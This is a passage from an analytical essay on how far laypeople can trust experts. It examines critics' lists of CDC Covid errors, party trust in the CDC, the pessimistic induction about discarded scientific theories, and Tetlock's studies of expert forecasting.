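Piper (2023), in *‘Unacceptable Incompetence’*, describes how Haslam and three others compiled the list of 25 errors. From 2021, they followed the news, the CDC's journal and Twitter accounts, and meetings of its vaccine advisers, and collected reports that other people sent them. Once the other three agreed that an error was a matter of fact, Haslam made the final decision on it. Their abstract, reproduced in the Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *Here’s One Good Reason Americans Don’t “Trust the Science”*, classifies 20 of the errors as exaggerating the severity of Covid, three as both exaggerating and understating it, one as neutral, and one as exaggerating the risks of a vaccine.

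Some of the errors were serious. The CDC repeatedly promoted a claim that Covid was among the top five causes of death in children, and Walensky repeated it at a White House briefing. The study behind the claim compared 26 months of deaths in which Covid was a contributing cause with 12 months of deaths in which other diseases were the main cause. Another error put children's share of Covid deaths at 4% when it should have been 0.04%. The critics reported 16 of the errors to the CDC, which corrected 13 at least in part.

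None of this gives an error rate, because nobody has counted how many Covid figures the CDC published in the period. The list also omits an unknown number of errors, as its compilers suggest, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC repeatedly spread COVID misinformation, researchers say*.

The critics found 20 exaggerations and no clear understatements, which would happen about once in a million tries if honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to go either way. But the critics had chiefly been looking for exaggerated risks, especially to children, and people who wrote to them probably had too. If the CDC had made 100 errors in each direction, and the critics had noticed one in five of the exaggerations and almost none of the understatements, they would have produced much the same list.

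This objection doesn't apply to the gap between the CDC's two counts of child deaths. The agency's online tracker consistently showed more deaths among children than its own statistics centre, which counts them from death certificates. Both were counting the same thing, so the gap doesn't depend on which mistakes somebody noticed. In March 2022 the agency removed 72,277 deaths from the tracker, including 416 of children, and blamed "coding logic errors", according to Vote Smart's *EC Republicans Open Investigation into CDC Database Overcounting Child COVID Deaths*. That cut the tracker's count of child deaths by about a quarter. However, a single coding fault can produce many wrong numbers, so the 20 exaggerations may amount to far fewer independent mistakes.

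An agency's errors can lean one way without anyone lying. People check surprising numbers and let expected ones pass, so an agency worried about complacency will catch figures that understate a risk sooner than figures that overstate it. A reader who knows which way the errors lean can adjust for it, as with the recent downward revisions to jobs figures. Anyone can compute the average revision from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' complete record. To estimate the lean in the CDC's figures, a neutral team would have to check a few hundred of them, chosen at random.

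Høeg's testimony made the list sound more lopsided than it was. She told Congress that the errors had overestimated the risks 94% of the time, particularly in children. That figure applies only to the 16 errors about children, 15 of which exaggerated the danger. For the full list, the share was 80%. Health agencies also erred in the other direction in 2020, before the list begins, when their mask advice and denial of airborne spread made the virus seem easier to avoid than it was.

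### Critics, defenders and official inquiries

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, who wrote *In Covid's Wake* (2025), told Undark that it is far from clear whether the benefits of the restrictions outweighed their costs (*Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?*, 2025). Their book compares American states, as summarised in the Claremont Review of Books. California kept its stay-at-home order for over 150 days and New Mexico for nearly 250, while seven states had none. Macedo and Lee found that death rates did not depend on how early an order came, how long it lasted, or how long schools stayed closed. States with higher vaccination rates did have fewer deaths.

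The result weakens the claim that long closures saved many lives, but it can't show that they saved none. With only 50 states to compare, differences in age, health and housing could easily hide a moderate benefit. States with worse outbreaks may have kept their orders longer, which would also hide any benefit, and many people stayed at home without an order. *Reflections and Revisionism*, a Michigan Law Review essay on the book, points out that officials were acting while the virus killed millions of people and severely strained hospitals.

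Macedo and Lee's sympathisers also object to how health leaders treated dissent. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the vulnerable and letting others live normally. Peterson (2025), reviewing Macedo and Lee's book, writes that Fauci and Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health, persuaded the media to ignore the three scientists, although the declaration stayed within what was scientifically probable. Peterson is too generous to the declaration, which did not explain how to shield old people living with younger ones and came two months before the first vaccine. But if experts have reason to fear dissenting, their agreement is weaker evidence, because some may be silent for reasons unrelated to the science.

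Official inquiries have reached different verdicts on whether governments did too little or too much. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the British government had done "too little, too late", and cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. A Republican-led subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded in December 2024 that American officials imposed too much, including long school closures that the science did not support. Its Democratic members published their own report. Both verdicts could be right because the two countries made different decisions, but a layperson who read only one would get the wrong idea of how health officials usually err.

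### Past errors as grounds for an executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that used past errors to justify new rules for federal science. He wrote that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years, and that agencies had contributed by using scientific information "in a highly misleading manner". His three main examples were the CDC's school guidance, which included edits from a union; a worst-case assumption about right whales, which fisheries officials had used and a federal court had rejected; and the use of an extreme scenario in climate studies.

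Each example has some substance, but the three are not a random sample of the thousands of scientific judgements that agencies make, and the order gives no total for those judgements. All three are cases of too much caution, though the administration could have found errors in the other direction in its own first term. ProPublica's *Inside the Fall of the CDC* reports that in May 2020 the White House pressed the agency to weaken its guidance for churches. The CDC's journal had just described a choir practice after which 52 of 61 singers fell ill and two died.

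The claim about falling confidence is broadly right, but FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, responded in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that trust had recently risen, though it was still lower than before the pandemic. Pew Research Center surveys found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in October 2023 and 76% a year later.

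Trump's "gold standard science" order tells agencies to make their science reproducible, acknowledge uncertainty and weigh all the evidence. Had the CDC and WHO done that in 2020, they would have avoided some of their overstatements. The main objection is that the order lets a senior appointee, chosen by the agency's head, judge alleged violations. The epidemiologist David Michaels and the law professor Wendy Wagner, quoted in Environmental Health News' *Trump's "gold standard science" order gives politics control over public health*, say that this formalises political control. Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, calls the order a smoke screen. If the problem with the school guidance was that an outside interest influenced a scientific document, giving a political appointee power over such documents invites the same problem from another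 interest.

The administration has since applied the phrase to vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed others. In January 2026 the administration cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children, leaving parents and doctors to decide case by case on some, such as those against rotavirus and hepatitis B. Trump signed a further order in August. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) prioritizes 11 routine vaccines and argues that most peer nations keep vaccination rates high through trust and education, without mandates.

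Comparing countries is reasonable, although a schedule that suits a country with universal health care and few missed appointments may not suit another. The record of errors in Covid advice is a much weaker argument for these changes. An exaggerated count of Covid deaths, for example, has little bearing on whether newborns should get a hepatitis B shot. The evidence for the hepatitis B and rotavirus vaccines was gathered separately over decades, and neither vaccine featured in the disputes over masks, aerosols or schools.

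### Whether the old record still applies

A track record is of little use to a layperson judging a new statement if new people made that statement using new procedures. The CDC still counts deaths from death certificates, through mostly the same system, so its record on death counts remains a fair guide. But its vaccine recommendations now come from a different committee, under a secretary who has long campaigned against vaccines, so the record of the earlier committees should count for much less.

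Decades of good advice on children's vaccines are not enough reason to trust the CDC's new committee, and distrust of the agency over schools in 2021 is not a reason to believe its new leaders. The newcomers start with whatever trust their qualifications and methods deserve, and then build their own record. An early mark against them came in November 2025, when the CDC changed its website to describe the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a link. No study can rule out every possible effect, and large studies have repeatedly found no link.

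The White House pressured the CDC in 2020, union leaders helped word its guidance in 2021, and a health secretary replaced its vaccine advisers in 2025. The people and their aims were different each time, but each episode is evidence that outsiders can influence what the agency publishes. This vulnerability has persisted through changes in staff, which is a reason to give more weight to CDC statements that its current political leaders would rather not hear.

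### Trust by party in 2026

Trust in the CDC has closely followed party lines since the pandemic began. In March 2020, when officials were still advising against masks, 90% of Republicans trusted the agency for reliable information, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* by KFF, a health research organisation. By September 2023, 40% did. KFF found that Democrats' trust stayed high throughout the Biden presidency and began to fall only in Trump's second term.

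Two national surveys measured trust in the CDC in 2026, after the changes to the vaccine schedule. KFF (2026) asked 1,426 adults in January whether they trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* reports a poll of 2,205 adults about the agency's health recommendations. The poll took place between 19 March and 1 April, according to Scientific American.

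| Group | Trust on vaccines, January 2026 (KFF) | Trust in recommendations, 2025 (Harvard) | Trust in recommendations, spring 2026 (Harvard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55% | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 46% | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 43% | 63% | 67% |
| All adults | 47% | about 75% | 50% |

The polls show that about half of Americans trust the CDC and that Democrats' trust has dropped, but they differ on which party trusts it more. This is perhaps partly because KFF asked only about vaccines, which many Republicans already doubted, while Harvard asked about health advice in general. Any claim based on a single poll that Republicans now trust the CDC, or that they still don't, depends on how the question was worded.

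Democrats' trust fell by 58 points within a year in the Harvard poll. The errors of 2020 to 2022 can't explain that fall, because people had known about them for years. The cause was almost certainly the change of leadership and what followed. The earlier fall among Republicans is harder to interpret. Members of both parties heard the same reversal on masks and the same doubtful figures, but Democrats kept their trust at the time, so the errors alone can't have caused the loss. Republicans may have noticed the errors more, cared more about closed schools, or followed politicians they liked. No survey has separated these explanations, so Sandman's claim that the mask advice caused trust to fall remains a guess.

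Judging an agency by who runs it can be reasonable. If politicians can influence what the CDC publishes, a change of government is evidence about its next statement. But people in both parties seem to have changed their trust in the CDC much more because of who was in charge than because of any measure of its accuracy, and no one has produced such a measure for the CDC before or after the change. Parents also face a choice they did not have before the pandemic, because the American Academy of Pediatrics, whose childhood vaccine schedule used to match the CDC's, now publishes a different one. The Academy's own advice has been criticized too, by Education Next's reviewer, who complains that it was still arguing for mask mandates in schools in 2022.

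## Discarded scientific theories and the pessimistic induction

The critics who listed 25 errors by the CDC wrote about one agency over a few years. Some philosophers make a similar case about science as a whole. Chemists once explained burning with a substance called phlogiston, and physicists believed light travelled through an invisible ether that filled space. Scientists now think neither exists. A layperson who learns how many accepted theories have ended this way may reasonably ask why today's should last.

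People were already arguing like this in Paris in the 1890s, when several writers declared science bankrupt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy predicted in 1893 that later generations would regard some of the learning of his day much as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet replied that in 1823 two scientists had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the substance that colours blood, yet forty years later chemists had isolated and analysed it. Neither Tolstoy nor Richet tried to count how often scientists had been right.

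### Laudan's argument

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) presents the best-known modern version of the pessimistic induction. It argues against scientific realism, the view that the successful theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly. Realists defend this view with the no-miracles argument, according to which it would be a miracle for atomic theory to predict so much so accurately if atoms did not exist.

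Laudan answered with a list of twelve once-successful theories whose central objects, according to current science, do not exist. The list included phlogiston, the ether, the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy and the medical theory of the four humours. He added that for every highly successful past theory about real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones about things that are not real. Many philosophers have further concluded that because most successful past theories were false, most successful present ones probably are too. This argument is called the pessimistic induction.

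Laudan counted a theory as successful if it explained a variety of things and made predictions that tests confirmed. He thought realists needed this loose standard because few theories in history would pass a strict one, which would leave realists with little success to explain. Some of his examples would pass a strict standard anyway. For instance, the French physicist Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light led to the startling prediction that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a round disc's shadow, and this proved correct.

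Laudan complained that no realist had adequately defined "approximately true." If it meant having more true consequences than false ones, a theory could be approximately true even if every consequence scientists had tested so far was false, so approximate truth would not explain success. Laudan therefore relied on a minimum condition, that the main things a theory describes must exist. For example, no theory of genes could be close to the truth if nothing like a gene existed. By this standard the ether theory was not even approximately true, however well it predicted.

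He also gave examples of the opposite error, such as Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. It was unsuccessful for some thirty years, until geologists heavily modified it and it became orthodoxy. Using success as a sign of truth therefore produces both false positives, like the ether, and false negatives, like continental drift.

### The share of true theories

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objects that Laudan's evidence cannot support a conclusion about today's theories even if every example is sound. Suppose past scientists considered 1,000 theories, of which 100 were true, and that all the true theories and one in ten of the false ones succeeded. Suppose scientists today also consider 1,000 theories, but 800 are true, and the success rates for true and false theories are unchanged.

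| | Past | Today |
|---|---|---|
| True theories, all successful | 100 | 800 |
| False theories | 900 | 200 |
| False theories that succeed | 90 | 20 |
| All successful theories | 190 | 820 |
| Share of successful theories that are false | 47% | 2% |

In this calculation, a historian who studied the 190 successful theories of the past would find nearly half of them false, but would be badly wrong to expect the same of successful theories today. Success is equally good evidence of truth in both periods, with a likelihood ratio of 10. The results differ because the prior, the share of all theories that are true, has risen from 10% to 80%.

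Wray (2013), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, works through Lewis's example, which reproduces Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to one successful true theory. In the example, one theory in 25 is true, a fifth of true theories fail, and a fifth of false theories succeed. Of 125 theories, five are true and four of those succeed, while 120 are false and 24 of those succeed.

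Magnus and Callender (2004) point out in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that realists can make the same mistake. They compare the no-miracles argument to a medical test that detects every case of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who concludes that a positive result is 95% likely to be right is committing the base-rate neglect described in the opening section.

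Their version of the realist's calculation has the same gap. A realist might assume that 90% of theories succeed, that true theories succeed 95% of the time and that false ones succeed 5% of the time. A successful theory is then 99.7% likely to be true. But with those error rates, 90% of theories can succeed only if about 94% of all theories are true, so the realist has assumed nearly everything the argument was supposed to prove.

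Lewis's objection offers only a limited defense of realism. Wray points out that in Lewis's example a successful theory has only one chance in seven of being true. Even if one theory in ten were true and only one false theory in ten were successful, about half of the successful theories would be false. Realists need to show that most successful theories are true, but Lewis shows only that Laudan's list is compatible with this.

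Nobody knows the share of true theories in either period. Doctors can find out how common a disease is because infected people eventually develop symptoms. Theories have no comparable sign of being true or false, because a false theory can keep making correct predictions just as a true one does. Physicists refined Newton's theory for two centuries before replacing it. Magnus and Callender conclude that if philosophers had an independent way to find the share of true theories, they wouldn't need either argument, and that without one, each side has to assume a share that suits its conclusion.

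### Saatsi's reply

Saatsi (2005) argues in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* that Lewis misunderstood what Laudan wanted to prove. On Saatsi's reading, Laudan assumes, for the sake of argument, that success is a reliable sign of truth. It follows that today's successful theories are mostly true, and that most past theories are false because they contradict them. But many of those past theories were also successful, so the assumption undermines itself. This conclusion has no bearing on what scientists will discover next, and it would hold even if all of today's theories were true.

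This version also avoids a weakness of the simple induction. According to *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Jarrett Leplin observed that pessimists call old theories false because current theories contradict them. If they then conclude that current theories are probably false, they lose their reason for rejecting the old ones.

Saatsi also argues that Lewis's rates have no clear meaning, because nobody can say which theories to count as false and unsuccessful. They might be only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything that journals ever published. If the past in the table included another 9,000 false and unsuccessful theories, the share of false theories that succeeded would drop from 10% to 0.9%. Success would then look like a much better sign of truth, even though the 190 successful theories would be the same.

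This is a good objection to Lewis, but it also hurts Saatsi's version of Laudan's argument. How reliably success indicates truth depends on how many false theories fail, so if nobody can count the failures, nobody can show that success is unreliable either. Laudan's cases do establish that a very successful theory can describe things that don't exist, and the bright spot in the shadow is enough to establish this by itself. Saatsi concedes that the dispute threatens to collapse into nonsense if philosophers insist on treating it as purely statistical.

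Marc Lange, whose argument Saatsi also discusses, found a different gap in the simple induction. Imagine a new member of a ten-person board who learns that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. All 240 changes could have involved a single seat, so the newcomer can't conclude that most of the board will be gone within a year. Similarly, a long list of discarded theories might come from a few unstable fields. Lange says that to support a forecast about today's theories, a pessimist needs to show that at most moments in the past, most of the theories then accepted were false, which is much harder than listing failures.

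Saatsi answers that Laudan was not forecasting which theories scientists would replace. That may save Laudan's argument, but a layperson who asks whether a current theory will last is asking for such a forecast, and there Lange's objection still applies.

### Random samples of theories

Laudan admitted that a proper test would require "extensive sifting of the historical record", which he did not attempt, and he gave no count to support the ratio of six to one. All the theories on his list date from before the twentieth century, and he chose them because they had been successful and were false. The list is therefore the same kind of evidence as a critic's five errors from an unknown number of statements. Later philosophers have compiled lists with more impressive successes. Timothy Lyons lists 13 cases and Peter Vickers 20, including false theories that led to correct predictions about the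 light given off by ionised helium. These cases were also chosen, so they don't show how often successful theories are false.

Moti Mizrahi, who has also argued that expert opinion is weak evidence, tested the pessimistic induction on a random sample in 2013. He collected 124 instances of "theory" from various sources and picked 40 at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he classed 72% as accepted, 15% as abandoned and 12% as debated, which works out to 29, six and five theories. Mizrahi concluded that an optimistic induction would have more support than a pessimistic one. In 2016 he argued from further random samples that abandoned theories do not significantly outnumber those scientists still accept.

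Drawing at random is an improvement, but the sample is small. If the 40 theories are a fair draw, finding six abandoned is compatible with a true share of abandoned theories anywhere from about 6% to 30%. The pool may also be slanted, because people writing today mention current theories more often than forgotten ones.

A worse problem is that Mizrahi counted a theory as true if scientists now accept it. The dispute is about whether accepted theories are true. A scholar in 1750 who drew 40 theories from the books of the time and sorted them the same way would also have found most of them accepted, probably including phlogiston.

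Even a perfect count would make recent theories look more reliable, because scientists have had little time to overturn them. Suppose scientists abandon 1% of surviving theories every year, and that of 1,000 theories, 100 are 200 years old and 900 are 20 years old. Scientists will have abandoned about 87 of the old theories and 164 of the new ones, or 25% of the total. A random sample would suggest that most theories survive, although at this rate scientists abandon 87% of theories within 200 years. Given a fair list with dates, a historian could correct for this with survival analysis, as Gross and colleagues did for death sentences.

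Seungbae Park argues for optimism on the grounds that scientists produced far more theories in the twentieth century than in all earlier centuries, and that most of the successful ones describe real things by current standards. If so, most successful past theories do too. As the calculation above shows, this does not settle the matter, since scientists may still accept a recent theory only because it is young.

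### Scientists and unreliable witnesses

People usually distrust a witness who has often been wrong, and the pessimistic induction applies the same reasoning to scientists. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, compares scientists as the argument portrays them to the boy who cried wolf, then explains why the comparison fails. Repeated falsehoods suggest that a witness is dishonest or incompetent. But scientists test their theories and replace the ones that fail with others that contradict them, so even competent scientists who eventually reached the truth would leave a long series of false theories behind them.

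Lipton tests any such inference by asking whether the evidence would have been different if the conclusion had been false. If Kepler was right that planets move in ellipses, the astronomers before him would still have believed what they did, so their errors are no evidence against him. In the terms of the opening section, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A pessimist can reply that if scientists were capable of finding true theories, they should have found some by now. Lipton thinks it is far from clear that they should have, because most scientific work is recent and much more may follow. He adds that current theories rest on more data and better instruments, and that scientists built them knowing where the earlier ones had failed.

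That defence is strongest when the old errors came from a lack of evidence that scientists now have. It is weaker when they came from a habit that persists, like the belief in droplets among WHO's advisers, because the passage of time helps a field less if its members still judge evidence as they did when they made the errors.

### When a theory can count as a random draw

In the medical example, only 2% of the people who test positive are ill, because the doctor tests people at random. A patient who comes in after exposure to the disease is much more likely to have it. Henderson (2017) objects in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* that critics of realism assume, without justification, that a successful theory is a random draw from all theories.

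Nyström's *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (2025) summarises Henderson's alternative, which treats the high success rate of science as evidence that scientists tend to select approximately true theories. Florian Boge and Dyck reply that such a tendency doesn't determine what share of theories are true. If one theory in 1,000 is true and selection multiplies the odds of truth by ten, only about one in 100 selected theories is true.

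The conference abstract *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people commit this fallacy only when they have access to the relevant base rate, which nobody has for theories. Realists may therefore not be committing the fallacy, but they still have no basis for giving successful theories a high probability of being true.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way to get some information about the missing rate, and Nyström defends it. Their method uses the share of tested theories in a single field that made successful predictions. If false theories rarely succeed, a high success rate means that many of the theories are true. The share of true theories is at least the success rate minus the rate at which false theories succeed. In the table, 82% of today's theories succeed and 10% of false ones do, so at least 72% must be true. For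 the past, the same calculation gives at least 9%.

The method turns an argument about all of science into a question about one field, and further tests can gradually settle disagreements about that field's success rate. Someone still has to count the failed theories, which Magnus and Callender consider impossible. Nyström replies that a rough range may be enough.

Boge doubts that we can learn anything about a new theory from the success of older ones. He imagines an untested weather forecaster in ancient Greece and asks why we should trust her just because other forecasters had been somewhat successful. Nyström answers that the field's record is the right starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a theory, and that anyone with specific information should use that information, whether it counts for or against the theory.

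Boge's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a field's theories fall into five families that contradict one another, so at most one family can be true, and suppose this limits the share of true theories to 20%. If 82% of the theories succeed, then more than three quarters of the false ones must have succeeded too. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but says it counts against the premise that false theories rarely succeed, not against the way of estimating success. Laudan's original complaint was that false theories often succeed, and the statistical method cannot answer it.

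### Arguing theory by theory

Magnus and Callender recommend giving up "wholesale" arguments, which cover all or most of science, in favour of "retail" arguments about particular things such as atoms or neutrinos. Scientists settled the dispute over atoms in the early twentieth century through specific theory and experiments, especially Jean Perrin's 1908 work on the jittering of tiny particles in liquid, and did not need to know how often theories like atomism had been true. Max Planck, a prominent opponent of atomism, was among those who changed their minds.

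Retail arguments can still involve base rates, but scientists can often measure those rates. When physicists looked for the W particle, they had to know how often other collisions would produce the same traces, which they could work out from separately tested theories of other particles. Magnus and Callender call the difference between wholesale and retail arguments a matter of degree, depending on whether such independent checks exist.

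Their advice therefore still allows some judgements about a whole field. SCORE's replication rate for the social sciences is a useful general verdict because its denominator is known. Nobody has such a denominator for scientific theories as a whole. A layperson should take a list of discarded theories as a reminder that scientists can be wrong even when they have good evidence, but should not use it to calculate the chance that the next theory is wrong.

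Laypeople cannot assess the evidence for a theory as Planck did, but they can ask narrower questions, such as whether several independent methods support a claim and whether it has made predictions that could have failed. It also helps to separate a theory's predictions from its account of the underlying reality. Newton's theory explained 531 arcseconds per century of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's theory kept that result and explained the part that Newton's could not, while replacing Newton's account of gravity.

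Many realists answer the pessimistic induction by arguing that the parts of old theories responsible for their success usually survive. Fresnel's equations for reflected light, for example, outlasted his account of the ether. Kyle Stanford objects that philosophers identify these parts with hindsight, using current theories to decide both what was true in the old ones and what made them work. Realists reply that people can sometimes trace the source of a success without knowing what came later, as Einstein did with Newton's law of attraction. But physicists who believed in the ether could not easily have told which parts of their theory would last.

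The pessimistic induction doesn't matter much for most everyday decisions, because a patient needs to know whether a drug works more than why it does. It gives little reason to doubt predictions that scientists have tested, since it starts from the premise that the discarded theories were successful. Someone who dismisses a vaccine trial because doctors once believed in the four humours is using the failure of an old explanation of disease to reject a count of who fell ill.

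## Expert forecasts and the argument that expert opinion is weak evidence

In the pessimistic induction, the failures of past theories count as evidence against present ones. Moti Mizrahi sampled theories at random to rebut this argument, but he reasons similarly about individual experts. He argues that one expert's opinion is hardly evidence at all, because studies have found that experts are right only slightly more often than chance.

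### The argument and what it leaves out

Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, argues that an expert's word is a weak reason to believe a claim unless it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true. He supports this premise by asking whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. His second premise, based on studies of expert performance, is that an expert's word doesn't make a claim significantly more likely to be true. He concludes that arguments from expert opinion are weak, by which he means fallacious.

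The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it applies only when the truth of a claim is unknown and the expert's word is the sole reason to accept it. Mizrahi excludes cases where the expert reports what most colleagues accept, which he calls appeals to agreement. If the listener knows that the opinion rests on evidence, Mizrahi counts the evidence as a separate reason. Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, therefore calls the thesis correct but trivial, since the definition removes every strong appeal to expertise and leaves only weak ones. That criticism is a little harsh, because people do act on one stockbroker's forecast or one doctor's hunch. But the argument barely applies to an institution like the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes its methods and revisions.

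The argument that expert opinion is weak evidence leaves out agreement among experts, which makes a large difference. Suppose 101 experts are each right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 84% of the time. Real experts read the same reports and share assumptions, as the agencies that judged Iraq's weapons did, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the majority view of a field can be fairly strong evidence even when one expert's opinion is weak evidence.

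### Tetlock's forecasters

Mizrahi's best-known evidence is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to forecast events inside and outside their specialties. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. Reviewers often quote a figure of 82,361, which seems to come from counting the probabilities for each outcome separately.

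Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the method. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. One might ask, for example, whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the things that happen from the things that don't. He then compared the experts with several alternatives:

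| Alternative | How the experts did against it |
|---|---|
| Giving all three outcomes equal chances | Slightly better overall, but worse on calibration |
| Predicting more of the same | Slightly worse |
| Statistical models | Worse |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |

The "dart-throwing chimpanzee" that made the study famous gives every outcome an equal chance. This strategy can produce an excellent calibration score, because each of the three outcomes may well happen about a third of the time, but it doesn't help anyone predict which one will happen.

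A forecaster can score worse than the chimpanzee and still be informative. Suppose an expert always gives one outcome 60% and the other two 20% each, and the favoured outcome happens 45% of the time. The expert's average Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.68, slightly worse than the chimpanzee's 0.67. But knowing which outcome the expert favours still raises a listener's probability for that outcome from 33% to 45%. If the expert had given it 45% and split the rest equally, the score would have been 0.65, which beats the chimpanzee. The expert in this example is overconfident, and a listener who knows this can correct for it.

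On Tetlock's questions, someone who picked an outcome at random would be right about a third of the time, so Mizrahi is wrong to equate guessing with being right about half the time. An expert who was right on 55% of these questions would be doing very well.

The average also combines two kinds of expert. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the chimpanzee would have soundly beaten one group, while the other did better than the average suggests. Tetlock separated them mainly by how they thought. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, so the experts on television are likely to be a bad sample for judging experts in general.

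### How the choice of questions affected the result

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), complains that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions he considered dumb, which experts would nearly always get right and random guessers would not. He also sorted the possible answers into sensible categories, which kept random guessers from making predictions no economist would make, such as an economy growing by 40%.

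Tetlock had a good reason to choose hard questions, because asking whether France will exist next year reveals little about forecasters. But the error rate on hard questions cannot be applied to everything experts say. A reader's comment on Econlib (2005), where Caplan first wrote about the book, compares this to betting on American football. People bet on whether the champions will beat a bad team by more than the margin the bookmaker has set to make the bet difficult, not just on whether they will win.

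Caplan also predicted in 2005 that crackpots would use the result to demand equal time for their own views. Tetlock has since objected to how people read the book. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he, Karvetski and colleagues write that it did not show that experts were no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

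### What later research changed

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The winning team, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. Training in probability and averaging many people's estimates made the forecasts more accurate. On average, the volunteers were only about three percentage points too confident.

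The tournament therefore weakens any general claim that people cannot forecast difficult events. The Canadian intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied also did far better than chance. But the tournament's results are mixed for credentialed experts, because many of the best forecasters were amateurs. Laypeople can therefore compare the experts' forecasts with those of skilled amateurs.

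Tetlock and colleagues have also checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, and the forecasters had to work quickly, so the result is tentative. It still suggests that whether experts forecast better than other people depends on the subject, even within international politics.

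### The rest of Mizrahi's evidence

Mizrahi also cites research in which clinical psychologists got no better results from therapy than non-experts, and senior doctors predicted elderly patients' wishes about end-of-life care no better than interns did. According to other figures he cites, one diagnosis in 12 is wrong in a way that could seriously harm the patient, and later researchers reject about two thirds of findings in top medical journals within a few years.

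These figures don't show performance near chance. A one in 12 risk of a harmful mistake is alarming, but it is far below one in two. Interns are also medically trained, so matching them doesn't prove that someone is guessing. Mizrahi also cites the finding that professionals make more mistakes on tax returns than ordinary people do, but people with complicated finances may be more likely to hire a professional.

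In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, his 2016 reply to critics, Mizrahi concedes that the overturned medical findings don't support his second premise, because researchers back their papers with data, not their own authority. He cites several experiments instead. In one, neuropsychologists failed to detect adolescents faking brain damage. In another, experts did worse than non-experts at predicting how beginners would perform on tasks such as assembling a LEGO set. These are real failures, but the second concerns how well experts understand beginners, which is a different skill from doing the task.

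Mizrahi's 2016 reply also compares experts with novices instead of with chance. He defends the switch in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (2019) by arguing that a novice can only guess and so will be right half the time, which would make "no better than novices" the same as "no better than chance". This is true only for yes-or-no questions that the novice knows nothing about. A novice filling in a tax return doesn't guess at random, and Tetlock's undergraduates did worse than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability.

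### Seidel and Hinton

Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, accepts the first premise but disputes the second. He points out that predictions are unusually risky statements, and that experts also report established facts. A historian who can't forecast wars may still be reliable about when past wars began. Seidel adds that most of the studies cover politics, economics, medicine and psychology, where many causes interact, so they can't support a conclusion about experts in general.

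Mizrahi answers that some of the studies concern diagnoses and decisions as well as predictions. He also accuses Seidel of protecting expertise from evidence by declaring any field with bad results to be special. That would be fair if Seidel had said that economists are not experts. But Seidel is making an ordinary point about reference classes, and anyone who extends a result from economics to chemistry has to give a reason.

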